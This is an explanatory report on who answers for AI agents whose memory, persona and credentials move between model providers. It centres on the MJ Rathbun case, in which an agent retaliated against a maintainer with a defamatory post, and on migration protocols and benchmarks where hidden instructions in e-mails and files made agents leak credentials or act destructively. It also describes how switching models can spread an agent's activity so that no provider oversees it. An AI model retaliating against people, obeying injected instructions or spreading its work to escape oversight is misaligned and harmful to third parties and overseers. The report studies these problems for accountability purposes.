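# Who is accountable when an AI agent's memory and persona move between model providers

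## What moves with an agent and who is involved

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it remember earlier work, use tools such as e-mail or a web browser, and act over many steps. People use agents to write code, answer customers, manage calendars and make purchases. The language model usually comes from a large company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rest of the agent often belongs to someone else, who can replace the model with one from another company while keeping the agent's name, character, memories and access to accounts.

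Such a replacement is one form of migration, which means moving an agent's memory, persona or software so that it continues on another model or service. One good reason to migrate is that an institution tied to one model company has to accept that company's price rises, product withdrawals and changes of terms, as Liu (2026) points out in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University. But migration makes it harder to hold anyone to account when an agent does harm. The questions are who can be identified, who could have prevented or stopped the harm, and who pays for it. The company running an ordinary chatbot is a reasonable first answer to all three, but once an agent has moved, each question may have a different answer because different people hold different parts of the agent.

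### The parts of an agent

The base model is the trained language model that produces the agent's next output. It takes in text, returns text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and can output a request to use a tool but cannot use one. Other software, which engineers call the harness or often the scaffold, has to run the tool.

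Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. The harness assembles a block of text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some stored notes about the user and the request itself. It sends the block to the model provider, the company that trains or serves the base model. The model returns a short, fixed-format request to open the calendar. The harness checks this against the permissions in its settings, opens the calendar, adds what it finds to the block and sends everything to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on rounds. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs this system.

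An agent's memory consists of stored records of past interactions and learned facts that the harness later loads into the model's input. A persona file is a text file that describes who the model should be and how it should behave. OpenClaw is a popular open-source harness, and *Agent runtime*, part of its manual, lists a persona file named SOUL.md, a long-term memory file named MEMORY.md and a few others. OpenClaw adds their contents to the model's instructions at the start of each session, and anyone with access to the folder that holds the files can edit them.

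An agent's tools also move with it, along with the credentials they need, such as passwords, login tokens and API keys (codes that give a program access to another company's service). *AI Agents and Memory*, a New America policy brief, lists authentication among the components policymakers need to understand. Drawing on a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents* that an agent carries permissions, unfinished commitments and audit records from one session to the next as well as memories, and that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

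An agent's memory can move without its credentials. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, a rival harness made by Nous Research, can each import agents from the other. According to OpenClaw's *Migration guide* and Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw*, neither import includes API keys unless the operator asks for them. An imported agent can therefore remember a bank account but lack the credentials to access it.

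### Why memory and persona can change companies

Memory and persona reach the model only as text in its input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service for Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is stateless by default, so the operator's software has to send the full conversation with every request. A trial feature lets Anthropic keep a conversation between requests, but for no more than an hour after its last use. A developer can also write earlier replies in the conversation or supply them from another company's model, and Claude will continue from them as though they were its own.

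Long-term memory works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an arrangement in which Claude sends a request to read or write a file, and the operator's application carries it out on storage the operator controls. Anthropic's servers handle any text the application sends, but the files stay with the operator. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an agent called Ada that runs on Claude. Ada's identity consists of a document setting out eleven values, a fixed sentence that the software inserts at every call, and samples of Ada's earlier replies. None of this alters the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, so in principle Ada could run on any capable model.

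Some information is harder to move. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, a further round of training, can put information into a model's weights. An operator who rents the model cannot take those weights to another provider. When a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, it must be condensed, and Liu reports that one OpenAI service returns the condensed version in an encoded form that people cannot read. This is a problem for an operator who wants to switch providers, and a bigger one for an investigator who needs to know months later why the agent acted as it did.

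An agent's behaviour may change with the model even when all its text is transferred. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different families the same persona, a rule-abiding office assistant, and the same memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then they gave it a workplace decision in one of 12 regulated fields, in some cases with a deadline or an insistent manager, and challenged its first answer. Over 5,760 runs, every model answered that it would comply, but their decisions differed. Some swaps of model changed the agent's conduct significantly and others did not. The persona and memories greatly improved compliance on one model and made almost no difference on the other two.

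The researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the experiment does not establish how an agent with a year of its own notes would fare. It does give operators a reason not to rely on asking the agent after a migration whether it still follows the rules.

### Where the model ends and the agent begins

So far "harness" has meant everything that is not the model. Many engineers use the word that way, but the usage is not settled, and the disagreement affects who holds a person's data. *The shifting locus of AI portability*, published in September 2026 by the Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works on moving personal data between online services, addresses this question. It says people used to picture AI portability (the ability to take data or an agent out of one service and use it in another) as a transfer between model providers. With agents, it argues, the agent matters and the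 model does not. An agent is a model plus a harness, and the harness includes memory, working files and the rules that limit action. Personal data enters the model only through the context window, the text the model receives for a given output. On this view, the data was always outside the model, even when one company supplied both the model and the harness and nobody had reason to distinguish them.

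The distinction is less clear in actual products. Anthropic describes Claude Code, its programming tool, as a harness around Claude, although most people would call it an agent. The plain Claude chatbot also has a memory and guardrails, so it is more than a model. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, the tool descriptions and what the model retains between steps, and "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and executes its requests. Koodos Labs, a company affiliated with the Data Transfer Initiative, uses "context" for a further layer of personal material that a user might store separately. The essay concludes that the location of personal data in an agent is "unclear".

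Some of these differences are only in vocabulary, but a law that required model companies to hand over a user's data would cover a persona file under only some of these definitions. The Data Transfer Initiative also sees a trade-off in how the largest companies now sell the model and harness as one product. Bundling makes the data harder to separate, but it gives a regulator a single company to deal with. When an operator assembles an agent from several suppliers, the regulator no longer has that single company.

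### Four kinds of move

In the simplest kind of move, a user acts alone and imports memories into another chatbot. Claude can import and export memories, and Google has published guidance on bringing chat histories into Gemini. The user mostly transfers facts and preferences. The receiving company supplies the model and the harness, and it generally stores the imported memories.

An operator can instead leave the agent where it is and change the model behind the harness. In OpenClaw, one line in the settings names the provider and model, and a short chat command can switch them. The memory, persona and credentials stay in place. People who deal with the agent see the same name and e-mail address, and may not know that the model has changed. The only change the former provider sees is that requests stop arriving.

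Other operators use several models, choosing among them by task. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes how Hermes Agent lets an operator assign separate models to side jobs, such as summarising long conversations and classifying commands for approval. One company's model can then propose an action that a second company's model approves, based on a summary by a third company's model. Hermes can also switch models by itself. If the main provider fails and the operator has named a backup, Hermes continues the conversation on the backup model with its history intact, then tries the main one again at the user's next message. A rejected key triggers the switch immediately, so a provider that cuts off a misbehaving agent may just send it to a competitor. If the model itself declines a request, however, Hermes reports the refusal and does not try another model.

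An operator can also copy an agent and keep running the original. OpenClaw's instructions for changing computers cover settings, conversation history, memory files, API keys and logins for messaging services. The operator stops the program first so that the database copies cleanly, but copying deletes nothing, so the agent could then run on both machines. Some logins may break, and OpenClaw warns that restoring old data can put WhatsApp credentials out of sync. Apart from that, the result is two agents with the same history. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether both are the original. For someone trying to stop a harmful agent, the more pressing problem is that shutting down one has no effect on the other.

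### Who is involved, and what they can see and change

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) divides the people around an AI system into developers, deployers who adapt it for a purpose, users, and recipients, who experience its actions but had no part in producing them. The list is slightly longer for an agent that moves between providers, because one party can run its harness and another can keep its memory.

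| Party | What it can normally see | What it can normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that reaches its model, and the model's replies | The model's training, what it refuses, who has access, when it retires |
| Harness developer | Its own code, but seldom what a particular agent is doing | Default permissions, limits and logging in new versions |
| Memory or hosting service | The files and logs it stores, unless the operator encrypts them | Whether the agent runs on its machines and how long records last |
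| Operator | Persona, memory, settings and whatever logs exist | Nearly everything except the inside of a rented model |
| User | The conversation, and sometimes the stored memories | Their own requests, and sometimes the memories |
| Injured third party | The message, payment or deletion that did the harm | Nothing in the agent |

One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic sells access to Claude alone, for operators who bring their own harness, and also sells a ready-made harness that it runs on its own infrastructure. A hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is its operator, host and user. If the hobbyist downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public), the company that trained the model sees none of the agent's activity and cannot switch the agent off.

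### Why the three questions get different answers

In an invented case, a small firm uses an agent for its bookkeeping. In March, on company A's model, the agent reads a fraudulent e-mail and saves a note that a supplier has changed banks. In May the firm switches to company B's model. In June the agent finds the note and pays a client's money to the fraudster.

The client can identify the firm from the payment, but not company A or company B, whose names appear only in the firm's records. If the agent had acted through an anonymous account, the client might not have been able to identify anyone.

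Prevention is more complicated. Company A's model wrote the false note, and company B's model acted on it. Company B could not tell a bad note from a good one unless the memory carried its provenance, a record of where it came from and who wrote it. Testing B's model beforehand would not have helped, because Liu observes that evaluations of a model cannot detect a memory that someone poisoned two sessions earlier. The harness developer could have required human approval for payments by default, and the firm could have read the notes. By June, company B could still have closed the account, but company A could do nothing.

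Contracts, insurance and the law of negligence or product liability determine who pays, and that party is not necessarily the one in control. Reed and colleagues take the view that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control, and they find that these are spread across the supply chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know what they will use the models for but not how they tend to fail. Reed and colleagues propose keeping the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible and giving the others duties in proportion to what each knew and could have prevented.

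A simpler view is that the operator should answer for everything, because it chose the model and keeps the files and the keys. This view has some official support. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of people who manage AI in companies, reports that regulators hold the organisation deploying the agent responsible, not the model's vendor. But the practitioners in the study doubted that these organisations can watch every agent they run. Evidence may also be hard to get. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places accountability in the harness, because that is where actions are permitted and recorded, but a user who wants to dispute an action may have no access to the record. An injured third party is in a worse position, since they depend on an operator who may be hard to find or unable to pay.

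## MJ Rathbun, an agent run on several companies' models

In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer, who could find nobody to complain to. The agent's operator later wrote, in an anonymous account that nobody has verified, that the agent had switched among models from several companies. If the account is true, the case helps show whether spreading an agent across model providers makes it unaccountable, or whether a hidden operator is enough to do so.

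### From a rejected change to a shutdown

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts about the episode, Shambaugh explains that the project began requiring a human behind each contribution who could show that they understood the change, because coding agents had sent so many poor ones. Around 11 February, MJ Rathbun submitted a change through GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work on their code. The change replaced one function with a faster one in three places, and the agent measured a 36% saving in time.

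Shambaugh closed the request. He had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than coding it would have taken, because the project reserves easy tasks for beginners to learn on. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

Within two hours of submitting the code, the agent retaliated. It listed its steps in a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It had searched Shambaugh's GitHub record, found at least seven accepted changes of the same type, and contrasted his 25% speed-up with its own. It then published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it from the closed request. It also planned to watch for his response and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". According to Shambaugh, the attack was about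 1,100 words long, presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere online.

The agent soon apologised in the GitHub discussion and in a new post. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed it to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. About a quarter of the comments he saw online supported the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

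The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack before posting an unsigned explanation on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. On 21 February, Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported a notice on the agent's profile that it would cease all activity indefinitely. The operator was also deleting the agent's virtual machine and server, which probably destroyed the best evidence of what had happened.

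### How the agent ran

In an account that Shambaugh reproduces in large part, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran in OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator had sealed off from their own files. This setup protected the operator's personal data from the agent, but it did not protect the people the agent dealt with.

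The operator told the agent to create scheduled tasks in which it would check for mentions of its name, look for projects, submit changes and answer comments. It also had to keep a blog so the operator could read about its work without receiving messages. The operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to its attack, the operator wrote "you should act more professional" and says they sent nothing else.

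*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a harness that works with any company's language model. Its central program runs on the user's machine, where it manages conversations and tools and stores all data. There is no central server between the user and the agent, so OpenClaw's developers could not see what MJ Rathbun was doing.

The operator also reported switching between models from several providers, so that no one company had the full picture. Shambaugh's paraphrase leaves open whether the operator wanted that result or merely noticed it, while The Decoder presents it as the purpose. Neither account identifies the models or which one wrote the attack. The same persona can affect models differently, as it did in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, so MJ Rathbun may have been more combative on some days than on others just because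 its model had changed.

### A persona file with several possible authors

The operator published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The table compares it with the default file that OpenClaw supplies.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." | "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
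| Opinions | Have opinions | Have strong opinions, and don't stand down when right |
| Acting in public | Ask first when in doubt | No such line |
| Limits | Keep private things private, and behave like a guest in someone's life | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |
| Editing the file | The agent may update it and should tell the user | The same |

Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, a contrived prompt that gets around its safety training. This file contains only a plain description of a character, with no instruction to harm anyone.

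The missing line about asking first may matter more than the boast about being a god. OpenClaw has published more than one version of the default, and another version tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. It is unclear which version the operator started from, and therefore whether anyone deleted such a line. Even if it had stayed in the file, the operator's habit of replying "dont ask me" would have undercut it.

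Both the operator and the agent could edit SOUL.md. An agent that changes this file starts its next session from the new text and can then build on it, so several small edits could produce a character that nobody chose. Shambaugh suggests that, in this case, an agent that began as a helpful "scientific coding specialist" with opinions could have treated the rejection of its code as an attack on its identity.

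The wording gives mixed evidence about who wrote what. Shambaugh thinks the misspelt "Your a scientific programming God!" sounds human, as does a free-speech line mentioning the "1st ammendment", while many other lines read like AI prose. The operator claimed not to know when the free-speech line was added to the file or changed. They may have forgotten writing it, or may have been playing down their part. The agent could also have picked it up elsewhere, such as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time.

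Some of the tone may come from OpenClaw. Its guide to writing the file recommends calling out bad ideas early and staying concise, and MJ Rathbun's file has lines on both. The guide gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, but it warns users to check that the tone suits public replies. Either the operator or the agent could have borrowed from advice like this.

The agent was instructed to tell the user about any edit, but nothing in the software forced it to comply, so the instruction does not establish that the operator knew about the changes. Before the shutdown, the agent published its own copy of the file, which matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end. The match suggests that the file is genuine but does not show who wrote it. An investigator would have needed a dated history of edits to determine that, and any history on the virtual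 machine was probably lost with the machine.

### The odds that the agent acted alone

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He used GitHub data to show that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The research and the two long posts also came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. The agent's posts have the habits of AI writing, while the operator's has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not fit a troll. If the agent did act on its own, Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is that the operator wrote some combative lines, the agent added others, and the operator paid little attention.

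Shambaugh estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole explanation, and was able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. They waited six days to come forward and then gave a half-hearted apology. They may also have had a profit motive, since someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread, although Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists.

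The last 5% covers the possibility that a human was posing as an AI. Nobody had documented an attack of this type before, and Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people pretending to be agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was similarly wary, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and describing a large amount of plainly human activity on Moltbook.

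Much of the evidence for autonomy rules out a human posing as the agent, but not an operator telling the agent to write about Shambaugh. A single message with that instruction would have produced the same fast research, prose and GitHub record. The evidence against such a message is mainly the operator's denial, comments from an account the operator controlled, and the lack of an obvious motive. The operator showed they had access to the agent's blog by posting on it, but that doesn't confirm their story. The 75% estimate is therefore one person's judgement, though Shambaugh knows the case well and had little reason to be generous to the operator.

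Shambaugh argues that the exact scenario does not matter, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. That is a fair point about the threat to the public, but it is less convincing about accountability. An operator who ordered the attack intended the harm, while one who left the agent alone may only have been careless, and courts often treat the two differently.

### Who could be identified, who could have stopped it and who pays

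The operator had the most control over the agent and was the hardest to find. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The operator could have required approval before each post, withdrawn the agent's GitHub credentials, rewritten its persona file or switched off its machine, which the operator eventually did. The agent was therefore wrong when it argued in a GitHub comment that its operator had limited responsibility because a manager can retrain or dismiss a subordinate but can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

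*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that anyone had pursued or considered a legal remedy. To get compensation, Shambaugh would have needed the name of someone to sue and a court willing to award damages for harm to reputation.

The model providers are also unidentified. The provider whose model was in use could have prevented the attack if the model had refused to write the post. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites, but whichever model the agent was using complied. After the attack, a provider could have closed the operator's account. Nguyen and colleagues observe that OpenAI, a sponsor of OpenClaw, supplies core reasoning capability for the system without bearing responsibility for the results. Their observation is about OpenClaw in general and is not evidence that MJ Rathbun ran on an OpenAI model.

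OpenClaw's developers are easy to identify, since Peter Steinberger started the project in public and hundreds of people have contributed to it. They could have made human approval the default for public posts, but they could not have stopped this agent once it was running, because their software was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and had no central off switch. They distribute it under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that disclaims liability. Shambaugh never accepted that licence, so whether the disclaimer would defeat a claim from him is a separate legal question.

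GitHub was best placed to see the attack. It hosted the rejected code, the comments and the agent's blog, so the whole public sequence was on its systems whichever model was running. GitHub could have removed the post or suspended the account, though it could not easily have predicted the post. It may also have held records that would help identify the operator. Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners. At present, an injured person depends largely on a platform's own policies or on a court order.

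### Whether the mix of models caused the gap

Even if no company saw everything the agent did, a provider could have recognised this attack, so the mix of models may not fully explain why nobody could answer for the agent. If one commercial model handled both the research and the writing, its provider probably received Shambaugh's comment, the material about him and the finished post, all within two hours. It would have lacked the agent's earlier history but hardly needed it. Whether the provider would have noticed depends on how closely labs monitor such traffic. This argument fails if the agent changed models partway through, or if it used an open-weight model on a machine the operator controlled.

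Changing one fact at a time suggests that the operator's anonymity explains most of the accountability gap. Shambaugh would still not have known which company to approach if the agent had used a single company's model and its operator had stayed anonymous, and that company might have refused to name its customer. If the operator had instead used several models under their own name, Shambaugh could have written to them that morning to ask them to take down the post and stop the agent, and he would have known whom to sue.

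Another event from the same week supports this view. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the attack that attributed AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. An AI had produced falsehoods about Shambaugh in both cases, but this time everyone knew who had published them. Shambaugh treats the correction as an example of accountability working.

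Using several companies' models would have made it harder for any one provider to stop the agent by cutting off access. It also makes the attack harder to reconstruct, because an investigator would have to identify the companies involved and ask each for its part of the record. Knowing who the operator was would not by itself explain why the agent wrote the post.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a broader explanation, arguing that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They wrote 20 questions to detect the conditions responsible and found 17 of those conditions in OpenClaw, including the lack of a kill switch and the spread of responsibility among developers, model companies and operators. The total is less damning than it sounds, partly because one condition, that the agent is not a natural person, is true of every AI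 system. They also conclude that the person formally responsible had no authority to intervene, which may be true of OpenClaw's developers but not of an operator who could switch the machine off. They accept that new rules or different incentives could remove most such conditions.

They also emphasise that the agent had a human-seeming identity while its operator was invisible. The invisible operator matters more, because Shambaugh knew from the beginning that he was dealing with a machine but had nothing linking it to a person. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that the agent's profile was full of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw, and the agent complained in its own post that Shambaugh had rejected it for being an AI.

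That link might have been recoverable, although Shambaugh first assumed that finding the computer behind an OpenClaw agent was impossible. Slashdot's report mentions a virtual private server, which people usually rent from a hosting company, and hosting companies keep customer records. Commercial model providers also have billing records. These records might have led to a false name or a dead end, but there is no public sign that anyone with the power to demand them did so.

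Deleting the machine also did not remove the persona. SOUL.md is now public, so anyone could load it into OpenClaw or Nous Research's Hermes Agent and start a new agent with the same character on another company's model. An agent identifier that recorded only the name MJ Rathbun would not help the next victim, who would need to know who was running that copy.

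## Moving the Enoch agent from Codex to Claude Code

Anyone can load MJ Rathbun's persona file onto a new machine, but it is unclear whether that would continue the old agent or only imitate it. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, which Zhenyu Zhao and Roy Zhao published in September 2026, proposes a way to tell the difference. They tested it with Enoch, their open-source agent software, by moving one agent between computers and then from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to Anthropic's Claude Code.

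### What has to stay the same

The researchers divide an agent into a part that must continue and a part that an operator can replace. The continuing part is the agent's identity, memory and body. Identity is a private record of the agent's name, relationships and values. Memory includes unfinished work as well as past experience. The body is the agent's own code, with its prompts, tools, policies and tests. The replaceable part is the model, the harness and the host, the computer that runs everything. Chat accounts are also replaceable, since an agent still exists without Slack.

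Many engineers would count Enoch's body as part of the harness. It keeps the task queue, memory and permission rules, and calls Codex or Claude Code, which are themselves harnesses, to run the model and use tools.

To preserve continuity, a pure migration must keep the agent's identity and body the same, but its memory can change as long as the new memory is a traceable continuation of the old one. If v is a version and t is a moment in time, this requires v_I(t+1) = v_I(t) for identity, v_B(t+1) = v_B(t) for the body, and v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1) for memory, where ≤ means "is traceably continued by". Any other change needs its own authorisation.

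This definition doesn't include behaviour, so an agent that acts quite differently on its new model still counts as the same agent if its records and authorisations are in order. That is useful for tracing who decided what, but it could mislead anyone who expects an agent with the same name to behave the same way.

### Six steps and six conditions

A migration under this scheme has six steps:

1. Stop the old installation from taking new work, and raise a counter called the authority epoch. Software that checks the counter will then reject anything the old installation tries to do. The researchers call this fencing.
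2. Save a checkpoint that lists the versions of the identity, memory and body, the pending tasks and any files they need. Passwords can stay behind.
3. Check the saved files for damage, confirm their history, and make sure the new host can do what the tasks require. Nothing on the new host changes until this is done.
4. Connect the new host's own model service, chat accounts and credentials.
5. Install the saved state and open fresh sessions. The old provider's chat transcript does not automatically become memory.
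6. Run health checks, claim a new epoch, find out whether any interrupted action took effect, and resume the same tasks.

People decide whether to release secrets, change the agent's identity or put the new installation in charge, unless they delegate those decisions.

A valid move must also meet six conditions. The researchers list the gaps in their own evidence for each one.

| Condition | What it requires | What the live tests did not cover |
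|---|---|---|
| Identity | The same identity version, with a traceable history | An authorised change of identity |
| Memory | A continuation or valid conversion of the old memory, with no silent reset | A crash halfway through converting files |
| Body | The same code, unless someone separately authorises a change | A move combined with a code update |
| Authority | At most one cooperating installation acting for the agent | A detached copy, or a crash during an outside action |
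| Capability | Visible gains and losses in what the agent can do | A move to a host that lacks a needed ability |
| Self-description | No confusion between the agent's name and the name of its software, account or computer | An environment that supplies a conflicting name |

The capability condition bears most directly on safety. The researchers argue that a missing ability should stop a task, and that a new ability should need permission. For example, an agent that moves to a server holding the company's payroll passwords should need permission to use them.

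### What happened when Enoch moved

The Enoch agent was already in use and had a private long-term memory. It went from a laptop to a desktop and back, using Codex and Slack throughout. The researchers then replaced Codex with Claude Code on the laptop, which also changed the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5. Finally, they replaced Slack with Telegram. The digital fingerprints of the identity and memory matched across the moves, as did the code version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks.

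Those 22 tasks were historical. The agent had no unfinished work and no outside action pending when it moved, so this case shows little more than that its records arrived intact. The researchers chose which observations to report and have kept the agent's memories and conversations private, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

A separate test moved unfinished work from a laptop to a desktop, both running Codex. The model on the laptop tidied four records, and the software saved the result and paused. The desktop checked the saved file, resumed the task and calculated the correct totals. The laptop installation would not restart afterward.

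The most controlled study involved five round trips between Codex and Muse, another AI service. Each trip used a fresh agent with three numbers and a multiplier. Codex added the numbers, the agent moved to Muse, and Muse multiplied the subtotal. The agent then returned to Codex, which had to recall the result and a memory marker from each service. In five control runs, agents did matching calculations but paused and resumed on one machine instead of migrating. All ten runs succeeded on the first attempt.

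The tasks were too easy to reveal a modest loss of ability. The trips also needed supervision, because an operator passed requests to Muse through its user interface. All the Muse cases shared one conversation, which weakens the evidence that the agent's own memory supplied the answers. The researchers disclosed an earlier pilot that the operator had to rescue, but left it out of the series.

In one planned interruption, they killed a program after it had sent a request to Muse but before the reply came back. Enoch kept the saved work, sent a new request with a new one-time code, rejected a reply carrying the old code and recorded the task as finished only once. A crash just after an agent has sent a payment would be harder to handle, because the replacement would have to find out whether the money had gone. Enoch is designed to stop if the payment service cannot confirm either way, but the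 experiment did not test this.

The researchers call their result "mechanical continuity". They do not claim that the agent behaves the same after the move, that any task can be moved, or that migrations are reliable without supervision. The logs record which model the software requested from Codex, but there is no independent confirmation of which model responded. The model behind Muse is unknown, so someone tracing a harmful action during the Muse stage could identify the agent and its operator but not the model.

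### Two copies with the same memories

If someone copies Enoch's folder to a second computer, both copies have the same name, identifier and memories, so either could answer any question about the agent's past. The researchers conclude that only a record of authority, not memory, can determine which copy may act. The copy the operator has put in charge is the continuation. The other can be a coordinated replica or a descendant with its own identity.

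Enoch enforces this rule fairly well on one machine, where the software checks the epoch before a protected action. Enforcement is weaker across machines. Exporting an agent fences the old installation and gives the new one a higher epoch, but the two computers share no lock. If a move fails, a person can reactivate the old installation after confirming that no new one is running. The software does not check this with the other computer, so a mistaken confirmation could leave two agents active.

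The protocol cannot stop a copy of Enoch that has its own working credentials. Slack and Telegram check passwords and tokens, not Enoch's epoch, and a bank would do the same. A copy made before the move, or one whose owner has removed the epoch check, can therefore log in and act as before. The researchers' guarantee excludes such copies. Stopping one requires somebody to revoke its credentials, or an outside service that can tell old epochs from new ones. In practice, whoever issued the credentials has the power to stop the copy.

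The same problem could let a dishonest operator blame a stray copy for a theft. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that there is no certain way to tell one agent from thousands of others built the same way, and that fraudsters could run swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents with plausible deniability. The epoch log might expose such a lie, but the operator keeps the log.

*Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) takes a database engineering approach to the problem with a design called the Continuity Kernel. A model or tool can propose a change to an agent's stored state, but only a separate program can accept it, whereas MJ Rathbun could rewrite its own SOUL.md. Each proposal must name the exact version it builds on, and each version can have only one accepted successor. The program checks permissions as they stood before the change, so an agent cannot grant itself a permission in the same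 edit that needs it.

The Continuity Kernel transfers control by removing the old writer before it activates the new one, so nobody can write in between. Restoring a backup brings back old content but not old credentials. He and Yu used a computer to check every sequence of up to seven steps under a simplified version of these rules. The check covered about 2.8 million states and found no violations. This is better evidence about the logic than Enoch's handful of runs, but it involved no working agent.

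The design has limits similar to Enoch's. It does not govern prompts, model weights or actions on other companies' systems, and a false memory can pass its policy checks. In the bookkeeping example, it would have kept a good record of the fraudulent bank details but might still have accepted them.

### How one persona behaves on different models

Neither design tests whether an agent remains as safe on its new model. The experiment by Kang and colleagues comes closer. They put a rule-abiding office assistant under pressure on three models, after first running each model twice with the same files to see how much its behaviour varied without a swap. After pressure, the assistant followed the rules in 93.8% of runs on GLM, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 97.1% on Gemma. The change was significant for swaps between Gemma and either of the other models, but not for a swap between GLM and DeepSeek.

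These gaps are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek only just reached significance. More strikingly, Gemma was the least compliant of the three without the persona and memories, at about 91%, and the most compliant with them. Kang and colleagues also tried a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not. The note made no significant difference on any model, so an operator cannot count on a reminder like this to fix a bad match.

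*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents PAI-Bench, a test that separates what an agent can recall about itself from what it expresses and how it acts. Zhao and Zhao installed 16 invented identities on three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, and gave each combination 32 tests. Each identity had a parent, the agent it descended from. The models named the parent in all 48 cases when asked for it, but only once when asked for a short self-portrait that included where the agent came from. The software's label appeared in 39 of the 48 self-portraits, the kind of confusion that Enoch's self-description condition is meant to prevent.

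The models differed more in behavior than in recall. On one set of eight identities, their recall scores ranged from 71% to 78%, while their scores for acting on the identity's values and habits were 56% for Luna, 57% for Terra and 80% for Sol. An operator who tested only the agent's memory would have seen little difference between Luna and Sol.

PAI-Bench is a starting point, but it does not measure migration, because Zhao and Zhao set up each agent afresh and used models from one company. They also relied on AI judges, and a Claude judge scored the same answers 12.5 percentage points lower on average than the main OpenAI judge. The safety results, which they report separately, were steadier, with all 144 answers containing some sign of refusal. But the safety questions openly asked for things like deception or invasion of privacy, and an agent in use is more likely to meet a harmful instruction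 hidden in ordinary work.

Hidden instructions produced much larger differences between models. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the standard OpenClaw set-up and changed only the model. They placed malicious instructions in e-mails, web pages and the files that tell an agent how to do its work. The agent completed the harmful action in 40% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% on GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. It never passed on credentials or carried out a destructive action on Sonnet, but did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases on GPT-5.1.

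*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) reports an even wider range. Without extra defences, OpenClaw agents blocked 83% of attacks when running on Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% when running on DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. They still show how much an operator could once change an agent's safety by editing one line in its settings.

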